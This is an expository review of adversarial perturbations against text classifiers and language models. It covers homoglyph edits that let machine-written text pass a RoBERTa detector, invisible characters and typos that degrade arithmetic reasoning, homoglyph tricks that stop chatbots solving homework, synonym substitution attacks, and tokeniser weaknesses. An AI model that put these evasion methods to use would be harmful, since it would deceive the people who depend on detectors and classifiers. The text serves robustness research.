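Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested whether more homoglyphs fool a classifier more often, using a RoBERTa model trained to tell machine-written text from human writing. They replaced a growing share of characters in machine-written texts with homoglyphs and counted how many texts passed as human.

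| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts that passed as human | Average "machine" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Beyond 15%, additional homoglyphs make almost no difference. Creanga and Dinu attribute the attack's success to rare or unknown tokens but don't explain why it levels off. At 10%, the detector catches 68% of the texts and the average score is 0.682; at 20%, it catches 59% and the average is 0.590. The detection rate and the average score would be this close if nearly every text scored close to either 1 or 0. The edits therefore seem to flip the scores of some texts completely and barely affect the others, however many letters are replaced.

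A bias towards the answer "machine" would explain this behaviour. At its normal threshold, the detector labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written, so it may often give garbled text that label too. This is a guess. A table elsewhere in the study also gives the attack's success rate at the same threshold as 30% instead of 41%, with no explanation of the difference.

The ceiling does not apply to all homoglyph attacks. When Wolff and Wolff replaced every "e" and "a" with its Cyrillic counterpart, their RoBERTa detector's detection rate for machine-written texts fell to 0.26%. These two letters make up roughly a fifth of English text, so Wolff and Wolff replaced a similar share of characters to the 20% at which Creanga and Dinu measured 41%. The choice of letters may explain part of the gap, because Wolff and Wolff found that replacing vowels was much more effective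 than replacing the same number of consonants. The two detectors also had different training data.

Homoglyphs can cause damage without any sign of an error. Creanga and Dinu also tested a program that extracts verbs from a text, as the basis for a different kind of detector. With 30% of the characters replaced, the extraction failed in 5.2% of cases, but the verbs it found before and after the edits overlapped by only 30%.

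### Unusual tokens and added noise

RoBERTa and the other classifiers in these tests are small by current standards. Large language models are trained on far more misspelled and oddly encoded text. The effect of an edit depends on how well the model can recover the original words, which requires piecing them together from unusual tokens and ignoring characters that don't belong.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured the effect of invisible characters separately by inserting them after every character of a text, including spaces. They intended this as protection for online exams, since a candidate can read the question normally, but copying it into a chatbot also copies the invisible characters. They took these characters from a set of 256 variation selectors, which are normally used to choose between forms of a symbol.

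With one insertion after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens, three for the letters and three for the noise. To find out how much of the damage comes from splitting the word, Zhuo and colleagues also gave the models clean problems with one token per character. These are the results on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Normal text | One token per character | One invisible character after each | Three after each |
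|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Splitting every word into single-character tokens lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 5.3 for Llama3.1-70B. Adding one noise character after each letter lowered it by another 48.0 and 78.3 points, respectively. For models of this size, most of the loss comes from the noise rather than the unusual tokens. Splitting alone lowered accuracy more in smaller models, from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama3.1-8B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B.

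This is a much harder test than five hidden edits because at least half of the text is noise, but some models still performed well. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 94.4% of the clean problems, 88.5% with one insertion after each character and 70.6% with three.

Visible noise generally reduced accuracy more than invisible noise, but one result shows that the tokeniser still matters. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, so the original letter no longer had its own token. When they forced the tokeniser to keep all characters separate, this anomaly disappeared.

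### How models recover the words

Models do some of the cleanup as they write their answers. When Qwen3-30B was given problems with one invisible character after each letter, it often began by copying out the problem without the noise. The copy was correct in 22.4% of its responses, and 93% of those responses gave the right final answer. In another 44.9%, the copy contained errors or omissions, and only 28% of the final answers were right, which is no better than the 33% it achieved without writing a copy.

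Copying the problem seems to help models solve it, though easier problems might also be easier to copy. When the instructions told Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters first, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and with a worked example it reached 78.8%. Llama3.1-70B copied the problem in only 5% of its responses. With a worked example, it copied the problem every time, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.8%.

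The copying depends on what the layers have already computed. A model that followed a rule such as "skip every other character" would write "the" letter by letter, but Qwen3-30B wrote it as one ordinary token, even after an example that spelled everything out in single characters. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that hidden states come to represent whole words when clean text is split into single characters. Zhuo and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, focus mainly on the real characters. They hypothesize that the model learns to give the noise less weight from layer to layer.

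The pattern of failures suggests that the model doesn't use a fixed rule to handle the inserted characters. A fixed rule would work as well on a long text as on a short one, but Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one insertion fell from 43.4% to 5.2% when a long, irrelevant introduction came before the problem. Without noise, the introduction made hardly any difference. Irregular noise was also harder to handle. Accuracy was 25.8% when the number of insertions varied randomly between zero and two, which still averages one. The variety of inserted characters had the largest effect. In one comparison, the model solved 67.1% of the problems when the inserted character was always the same and 2.2% when it came from the full set of 256.

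### Typing errors in arithmetic problems

Ordinary typing errors add far less noise than this, but they can destroy information because a wrong key replaces an original letter, whereas invisible characters leave every letter in the text.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, compared three kinds of change. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapped two adjacent letters, or added filler words such as "um". They altered between 5% and 30% of the words, with one edit in each. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the researchers ran this three times with different random selections. The average accuracy of the four models on GSM8K was 69% with clean text and changed as follows:

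| Rate | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 55% | 69% |
| 10% | 56% | 44% | 68% |
| 20% | 38% | 23% | 69% |
| 30% | 19% | 11% | 69% |

Filler words lengthen the text without doing harm, so length can't explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the broken tokens. Across 4,160 answers that were correct before the edits, the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of which ones became wrong.

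Fragmentation can hardly be the whole explanation. Llama3.1-8B lost about 13 points in the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, which split every word into single characters. Here the same model lost 28 points, from 69.8% to 42.0%, when swaps affected one word in ten. The two studies used different prompts, but disrupting the tokens much less caused about twice the loss.

A separate check by Zhu and colleagues is also less clear than they suggest. They compared keyboard errors with neutral padding that produced the same number of tokens, and accuracy was 64.2% with the errors and 66.2% with the padding. On 500 problems, a two-point difference could be due to chance. Swaps lowered accuracy by only about one point in this check, but by 28 points in the main experiment with the same model and the same rate of swaps. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

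Numbers account for much of the rest. When a swap hit a numeral, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. A model can work out from context that "appels" are apples. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, nothing in the problem indicates the original number, and a person would calculate with 84 too. The edit has changed the correct answer, so it doesn't meet the definition of an adversarial example, and the benchmark counts a correct calculation as an error. Some of the losses in the table therefore come from how the researchers made the edits. The 33% failure rate for swaps in other words is still high, given that a reader can easily correct them.

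A better-controlled experiment confirms that the location of an edit matters. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in a relevant part of the same length. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the swaps were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21.0 points when they were in the relevant part.

They also looked at why a model fails to recover from a broken word. In the altered problems, the fragments often received more attention than their share of the tokens would predict. Suppressing this attention worsened results by up to 31 points on GSM8K, which suggests that the model needs the fragments to reconstruct the word. The researchers then ran the models on the altered problems while restoring the attention pattern, the embeddings or both from the clean versions. For Llama3.1-8B, restoring only the attention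 pattern widened the gap between clean and altered text by 41%, because the model concentrated on positions that still held the wrong tokens. Restoring only the embeddings closed 56% of the gap, and restoring both closed 71%. These figures come from only 100 problems, and those for Qwen3.5-9B were too uncertain to interpret.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) concludes that typos harm models less when they choose a label, as the film-review classifier does, than when they do arithmetic. Qwen's accuracy on multilingual arithmetic problems fell from about 40% to 27% at a noise rate of 70%, while the OLMo models lost less than ten points on a sentence-comparison task at the highest noise rate. Zhu and colleagues likewise call BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, comparatively robust.

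That description is too favorable, because with keyboard errors in 30% of the words, the four models' average accuracy on BoolQ fell from 86% to 56%, and random guessing would score 50%. On PIQA, where the model chooses between two solutions to a practical problem and guessing would also score 50%, it fell from 80% to 49%. Accuracy on GSM8K can fall further only because its answers are numbers, which a guess almost never gets right. With errors in 10% of the words, accuracy on BoolQ fell less, by nine points for keyboard errors and seven for swaps.

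Larger models do better. Llama-3.3-70B lost one point on GSM8K from keyboard errors in 10% of the words and 13 from swaps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost four and 15 points with reasoning off, and nine and 23 with it on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a long chain of reasoning carries early mistakes forward. But a model that reasons carefully about a changed number will also more reliably reach an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. Each GPT-5.4 figure is based on 100 problems, so part of the difference may be chance. Reasoning clearly helped in the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, where the noise left the numbers intact. With one insertion after each character, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 57.5%.

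### Homework problems with a misleading digit

A model can also reconstruct altered text incorrectly. It fills gaps with what it has learned to expect, which for a well-known problem may be the textbook version. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) use this in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* to stop students from having chatbots do their coursework. The teacher alters the text, and the student pastes it into the chatbot without noticing the change.

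ChatGPT and Gemini still solved a standard exercise about rational and irrational numbers after Alexander and colleagues had randomly replaced nearly all of its characters, which made it hard to read even for people. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a phrase that needed it, the models put it back without comment. The researchers think the models had memorized such exercises from textbooks and websites.

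They therefore changed the problem before disguising it. In one well-known puzzle, the solver must measure four gallons of water with jugs of eight, five and three gallons. The researchers replaced the 8 with a rare character that looks like a 6. A student reads "6-gallon jug", but Gemini didn't recognize the character and solved the familiar puzzle with an eight-gallon jug. Like the swapped numerals in GSM8K, the false digit works because the surrounding text doesn't reveal the intended number, although here the reader can still see it.

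More edits sometimes made the method less effective. In a problem about the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, the researchers replaced every 1 in the numerators with a look-alike of 7. ChatGPT read the unknown symbol as π, treated it as a common factor and otherwise calculated correctly. When only the first numerator was replaced, ChatGPT said some symbols had apparently not displayed properly, assumed the symbol was a 1 and solved the original sum instead.

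The researchers tried the method on 69 problems from a discrete mathematics course and report that it worked on all of them. It took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with about three replaced characters each time. They kept trying until the model failed, so the 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. They don't say which versions of the models they used or how many of the original problems the models solved. In at least one problem they replaced no characters, so the model evidently got it wrong without any homoglyph.

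Some of the failures are also debatable. In the exercise on irrational numbers, Alexander and colleagues asked about the product of 7x and y, where x is rational and y is irrational, and disguised the 7. ChatGPT proved the statement for x times y instead, which they count as incorrect. But 7x is also a nonzero rational number, so the same proof covers it with one additional remark.

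## Rare synonyms and other changes of wording

A spelling checker can catch "terrib1e" but not "execrable", which is a correctly spelled word. A film-review classifier may still misjudge a review that uses it, because the classifier learns from examples which label each word supports, and its training data contain few examples of a rare word.

A very simple classifier shows the effect. For each word, it counts the training reviews that contain the word and calculates a weight,

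w = ln((n + 1) / (p + 1)),

where n is the number of negative reviews and p the number of positive ones. (Adding 1 avoids division by zero.) The sum of the weights is d, the lead of "negative" over "positive". With invented counts, "terrible" has a weight of 2.1, "dull" has 0.8 and the other words in the review add up to −0.4, which gives the same d of 2.5 as before. Replacing "terrible" changes the result like this:

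| Word used | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Weight | d | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 816 | 99 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 92% |
| execrable | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| terriblesque | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| frightening | 49 | 99 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 43% |

"Execrable" means much the same as "terrible", but it occurs in only two training reviews, so its weight is about half as large. A word that never occurred in training has no weight. Replacing "terrible" with either one leaves the classifier with less evidence but doesn't change the label. Replacing it with "frightening" flips the label, because fans of horror films use that word as praise, which makes it evidence for a positive review. A thesaurus may list "frightening" as a synonym because "terrible" can also mean "causing terror".

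Weights based on small counts are also unreliable. If the only two reviews with "execrable" had been positive and compared a good film with its execrable predecessor, the word's weight would be −1.1 and the probability of "negative" would fall to 33%. An attacker who tries many rare words may well find one with a misleading weight like this.

A language model learns from general text as well as labelled reviews. That text probably contains "execrable" in similar surroundings to "terrible", so the two words can have similar embeddings, which seems to help the model handle rare synonyms. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) replaced up to a fifth of the words in each of a set of reviews from the film website IMDb, choosing both the words and their synonyms at random. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model,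 fell by about 6 percentage points. Two older kinds of neural network, whose only general training was in their initial word embeddings, lost about 13 and 18 points.

### Where the substitutes come from

Attack programs usually take their substitutes from a dictionary, from embeddings or from a language model. The most common dictionary is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. An attack called PWWS uses these sets but ignores which sense the text requires. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". Replacing "recommend" with "commend" would preserve the meaning, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend".

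Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts and found that only about 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original. Another 75% matched a different sense of the word, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. A program determined the sense of each original word, so some of the mismatches may be the program's errors.

Another source of replacements is words with similar embeddings. These include antonyms, because they occur in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists "fast" and "slow" among the pairs that end up close together, along with related words such as "English" and "Australian". Attackers can reduce this problem by counter-fitting, which moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. TextFooler, the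 attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), uses counter-fitted embeddings. These embeddings still have only one position for each word, even if it has several senses, so a neighbour of "terrible" may fit the wrong sense.

The attacker can also hide a word and have a language model such as BERT predict the missing word. Roth and colleagues consider these suggestions better than those from other sources because the model takes the context into account. They add that the model seldom suggests rare words, so this kind of attack is a poor match for BSI's "rare synonyms". A word can also fit the context and still change the meaning. For example, both "happy" and "terrible" fit the gap in "A dull film with a … ending".

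Chiang and Lee counted what 30 suggestions contain on average, again using news texts:

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

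Counter-fitting removes the antonyms, but very few synonyms remain. Chiang and Lee describe the "other words" as mostly unrelated to the original. But their count relies on WordNet, so this group also includes any usable substitute that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym. Attack programs filter the suggestions, for example by requiring a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new sentences.

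### How much rarity explains

Mozes and colleagues tested whether substitutes are rarer than the words they replace. They took the natural logarithm of each word's frequency in the training data and compared the averages. These are their results for attacks on RoBERTa with IMDb reviews, where the model's accuracy without an attack was 93.4%. The fourth column converts the difference between the averages into a ratio.

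| How the attack chooses | Original words | Substitutes | Originals more frequent by a factor of | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 87.3% |
| Random word, most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 41.5% |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 41.0% |

The substitutes were clearly rarer with all four methods. Some never occurred in the training data, but excluding them only reduces the factor for PWWS from 12 to about 7. Mozes and colleagues found the same tendency in a set of shorter film-review texts and in the two older networks, and used it to build a detector for altered texts.

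The first two rows are strong evidence against rarity as the main cause of the errors. Both methods replaced equally common words with almost equally rare ones, yet accuracy was 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with the most damaging ones. Random swaps produce a frequency gap even though they aren't chosen to fool a model. A word picked at random from a text is usually common, so most of its synonyms are rarer.

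One of the altered reviews shows how hard it is to separate rarity from meaning. RoBERTa rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the model rated the result as negative with 56.3% confidence. Both substitutes are rare, but they also match the wrong sense of the words they replace. When Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the originals, the attacks became considerably weaker. As they point out, this also leaves the attacks with fewer words to choose from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

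Word combinations can be rare even when the words are not. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed six attacks on BERT and two older networks. The average frequency of single words was lower than in the original text in 91% of the adversarial examples and higher in 8%. For pairs of neighbouring words, the figures were 94% and 4%. In one film review, one attack changed "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" was more frequent than "impressed" in the training data, but "stunning by" never occurred there, probably because it is ungrammatical.

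Lu and colleagues also made random substitutions using either rarer or more common words, and the models did worse with the rarer ones. Rarity may therefore do some harm by itself, although rare synonyms are often less exact too.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, avoided inexact synonyms by testing grammar. They gave language models pairs of sentences, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships", and checked whether the models gave the correct one the higher probability. The test covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each at three levels of word frequency. Words at the rarest level occur at most about once in six million words of text.

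Rare words made the sentences much less probable for all seven models tested in their basic form, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest level. The probability of both sentences in a pair fell, so the correct one usually remained more probable. Most of the losses came from contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word, for instance that "lauded" can be passive but "toiled" cannot. Classifying film reviews also requires such knowledge, because the grammar of "an execrable ending" doesn't show whether it is praise. The small average loss is therefore weak evidence that film-review classifiers can handle rare synonyms. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests how well models handle rare words from their own training text, found a sharp decline in performance from frequent to rare words.

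### Whether the meaning survives

A substitute word with the wrong sense may change the correct label, so the altered text may not be an adversarial example. Automatic scoring still counts it as a successful attack.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes in altered reviews preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for an attack based on genetic search, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other attack's had more errors than the originals. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to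 negative, and a human reader might well judge the altered review negative too.

Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter limits. They raised the required similarity of words and sentences to levels at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same, and they rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack success rate against BERT collapsed:

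| Test set | Task | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Comparing two sentences | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Comparing two sentences | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the remaining successful attacks are hard to dismiss. In a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead of seeing the film, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

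Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied do not preserve the meaning. They had people rate 100 individual swaps in context for each of four attacks, on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, which did best, 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). An attack counted as valid only if all its swaps were acceptable. If the swaps are independent, the probability of this for a text with i swaps is

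0.24^i,

which is 24% for one swap but only about 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of swaps that TextFooler actually made, the estimate came to about 4%.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps in a text are not really independent, but they expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower. The requirement that every swap preserve the meaning is a bigger problem, because it is too strict. A clumsy substitute for "Tuesday" may change what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. If the model then mislabels the review, the altered text is still an adversarial example. Hauser and colleagues also criticize the limits that Morris and colleagues chose, because these reject many swaps that people find acceptable. The success rates of 5% to 15% therefore probably underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

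Asking people to label the altered texts is a more direct test, and the results vary. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that people scored 94% when classifying IMDb reviews altered with WordNet synonyms, and rated the reviews 0.92 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. But Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both argue that people readily call two long texts similar if only a few words differ, so the question has to draw attention to the changes. For *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two questions meant the same thing in examples from TextFooler. Their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". A single bad substitute can change the correct answer for a short question, while a long review usually contains other evidence of the writer's opinion.

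People don't necessarily choose better substitutes than programs do. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that reviews altered by hand preserved the original sentiment less well than reviews altered by attack programs, and were about equally natural. Preserving the sentiment may be hard partly because the words that most affect the label tend to be the ones that express the opinion.

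### Synonyms and large generative models

Most of these attacks targeted BERT and other small classifiers, and there is less evidence about large language models. A 2025 attack called SCALA replaces words with synonyms using only the model's scores. Brucker, one of its developers, writes in *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations* that fine-tuned large language models remain vulnerable to it. His summary gives no success rates, and a fine-tuned model that returns labels is still being used as a classifier.

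Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, measured how rare wording affects models that write out an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase arithmetic problems from GSM8K, producing ten versions of each with common words and ten with rarer ones, and selected the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared both with the original. The researchers kept only the 738 problems for which all three were sure that the meaning was the same.

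| Model | Common wording | Rare wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.70% | 60.70% | 8.00 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.54% | 63.55% | 7.99 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.75% | 80.49% | 8.26 points |

Given the annotators' check, a change of meaning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the rare versions also had longer words or sentences, with an average reading level of grade 6.4 compared with 4.4, so they differed from the common versions in more than word frequency. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gap was only about two points.

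Two details call for caution. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored low for primary-school arithmetic even with common words, which suggests that something else in the set-up lowered their scores. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common version too. This is surprising, because changes of wording usually turn some wrong answers into right ones as well. Nobody searched for the wording that would do the most damage to a particular model, so an attacker might cause a drop of more than eight points. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

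### Rephrasing, rearranging and inserting

The model that rephrased the arithmetic problems in that experiment could rewrite whole sentences rather than only swap words. BSI lists rephrasing, rearranging and inserting as separate items. In their classification of attacks, Morris and colleagues note that rephrasing attacks don't aim to keep the number of edits small, unlike attacks that swap words or characters. For example, "The film is dull and it ends terribly" has the same message as the original review but shares only a few of its words.

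Rearranging changes only the order of the words. The counting classifier ignores order, so it would give "With a terrible ending, a dull film" the same score as the original. A language model's score can change because the model uses word order, which it needs to do because order often determines meaning. For example, "dull at first, then wonderful" and "wonderful at first, then dull" are different verdicts on a film.

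Added text can mislead a model even when every original word stays in place. The best-known demonstration is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by Jia and Liang (2017). They used a test in which a program answers a question about a paragraph, and they added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Suppose a paragraph names Anna Berg as the director of a 1998 film, and the question is who directed the film in 1998. The added sentence might be "Carl Lund directed the play in 1997." The correct answer is still Anna Berg, but a program that looks for similar wording may choose Carl Lund. Across 16 published systems, the average score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%.

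These systems are much older than today's large language models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The effect also depends on what the added text contains. Filler words such as "um" barely affected the arithmetic results of Zhu and colleagues, whereas Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to compete with the correct answer. An equivalent sentence for the film review would be "The cinema serves excellent coffee and wonderful cake." If "excellent" and "wonderful" each had a weight of −1.5 and the other new words had none, d would fall from 2.5 to −0.5 and the counting classifier would label the review positive.

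Adding a whole sentence is hardly a minor edit, because readers notice it at once. But it can be less likely than a synonym swap to change the correct label, since the original opinion is still there word for word. *AdvExpander*, which attacks models by adding text to sentences, found that people labelled its examples about as accurately as the originals, but were less accurate on TextFooler's less noticeable word swaps.

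## Tokens outside the vocabulary and tokens the model barely learned

In BSI's list of changes, Alt and colleagues include not only rare words like "execrable" but also words or tokens "that are not included in the LLM's vocabulary", citing *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* by Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023). Taken literally, this phrase fits only models that replace unknown words with a placeholder. Most current tokenisers can encode any string, so they split an unusual word into more tokens. A separate weakness, which the phrase doesn't describe, affects tokens that are in the vocabulary but hardly occurred in training.

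### Words that disappear

Many older language models had a vocabulary of whole words. When the input contained a word that was not on the list, the tokeniser replaced it with a single token that stood for "unknown". Suppose that the vocabulary of a film-review classifier contains neither "execrable" nor "exquisite":

| Review | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| A film with an execrable ending. | a · film · with · an · *unknown* · ending · . |
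| A film with an exquisite ending. | a · film · with · an · *unknown* · ending · . |

The two inputs are identical, so the classifier has to give both reviews the same label, and one of the labels will be wrong. More training can't fix this, because the tokeniser removes the difference between the words before the input reaches the model. The "unknown" token has its own embedding, but that embedding reflects a mixture of everything that wasn't in the tokeniser's vocabulary during training, such as surnames, typos and foreign words.

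An attacker can exploit this with common words too. If the vocabulary contains only whole words, any misspelling outside it, such as "terrib1e" or "terribel", becomes "unknown", which removes the original word completely from the model's input.

WordPiece produces the "unknown" token much less often, but a single unfamiliar character can still make it replace a whole word with that token. Suppose the toy vocabulary contains all the Latin letters but not the Cyrillic "е". If an attacker replaces the final "e" of "terrible" with that letter, WordPiece can match "terri" and "bl" but not the last character, so it outputs a single "unknown". The byte-based toy tokeniser would still have produced "terri" and "bl".

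### Byte fallback

A tokeniser can avoid unknown words if its vocabulary includes single bytes. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), UTF-8 uses 243 of the 256 possible byte values. A vocabulary with a token for each of these 243 bytes can therefore represent any text.

There are two common designs. GPT-2's tokeniser and many later ones start from bytes and merge them into longer tokens. The tokenisers of the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families have tokens for characters and use bytes only for characters that have no token, which is known as byte fallback. The result is much the same in both cases. With the seven merges of the toy tokeniser, unusual words come out like this:

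| Input | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| terriblesque | terrible · s · q · u · e | 5 |
| execrable | e · x · e · c · r · a · ble | 7 |

The tokeniser leaves "terrible" intact inside the invented word "terriblesque", so "terriblesque" may do less harm than a simple typo. "Execrable" breaks into many more pieces, even though it is a real word.

A string can still be out-of-vocabulary in the sense that it has no token of its own. Many ordinary words and names are out-of-vocabulary in this sense, and the model receives their full spelling split across several tokens. UTF-8 uses at most four bytes per character, so a word of n characters becomes at most 4n tokens.

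Land and Bartolo found one gap in this scheme. The tokeniser of StarCoder2, a family of code models, has no token for the byte F1 and outputs the end-of-text marker in its place. In UTF-8, F1 only begins characters from a range that Unicode has not assigned yet, so ordinary text doesn't contain it.

### How unused tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers usually build the tokeniser before training the model, often from a smaller and different collection of texts. A token can therefore be common enough in the tokeniser's texts to enter the vocabulary but hardly occur in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in that data.

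This can happen even if the two collections are identical. The toy tokeniser learned its merges from "terrible", "table" and "terrific". When it tokenises the same three words, "terrible" becomes one token, "table" becomes t · a · ble and "terrific" becomes terri · f · i · c. Of the seven tokens it created by merging, "bl", "te", "ter" and "terr" never appear, because a later merge always absorbs them. BPE keeps them in the vocabulary anyway.

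A model trained on these words would never receive "terr" as an input, so it would learn nothing about that token. If somebody then types "terrble", the tokeniser outputs "terr" and "ble". In a large vocabulary, a short fragment like "terr" is probably also used in other words, such as place names. Longer fragments fit fewer words. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", which is left over from the username "TheNitromeFan".

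A single document can also add a token to the vocabulary, because BPE counts how often a pair of tokens occurs, not how many documents contain it. StarCoder2's developers published the texts used to train their tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odder tokens to their sources. Several long ones came from one document that demonstrated the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating placeholder text. "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

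*From Where Words Come* (2026) used Land and Bartolo's software to sort the under-trained tokens of three code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of them were variable names or parts of variable names. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

### What training does to a token that never occurs

Many models store two lists of numbers for each token, and training affects them very differently. The input embedding represents the token when it appears in the text, and the output embedding helps calculate how likely the token is to come next.

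At each training step, an algorithm measures the model's error on a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. For a token's input embedding v, a simple version of the update is

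v_new = (1 − ηλ) v − η g,

where g is the gradient, η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the decay. If the token does not occur in the batch, its input embedding plays no part in the calculation and g is zero. After T steps without the token, its embedding is

v_T = (1 − ηλ)^T v_0,

where v_0 is the random starting value. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the embedding stays exactly where it started. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, only about 5% of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps.

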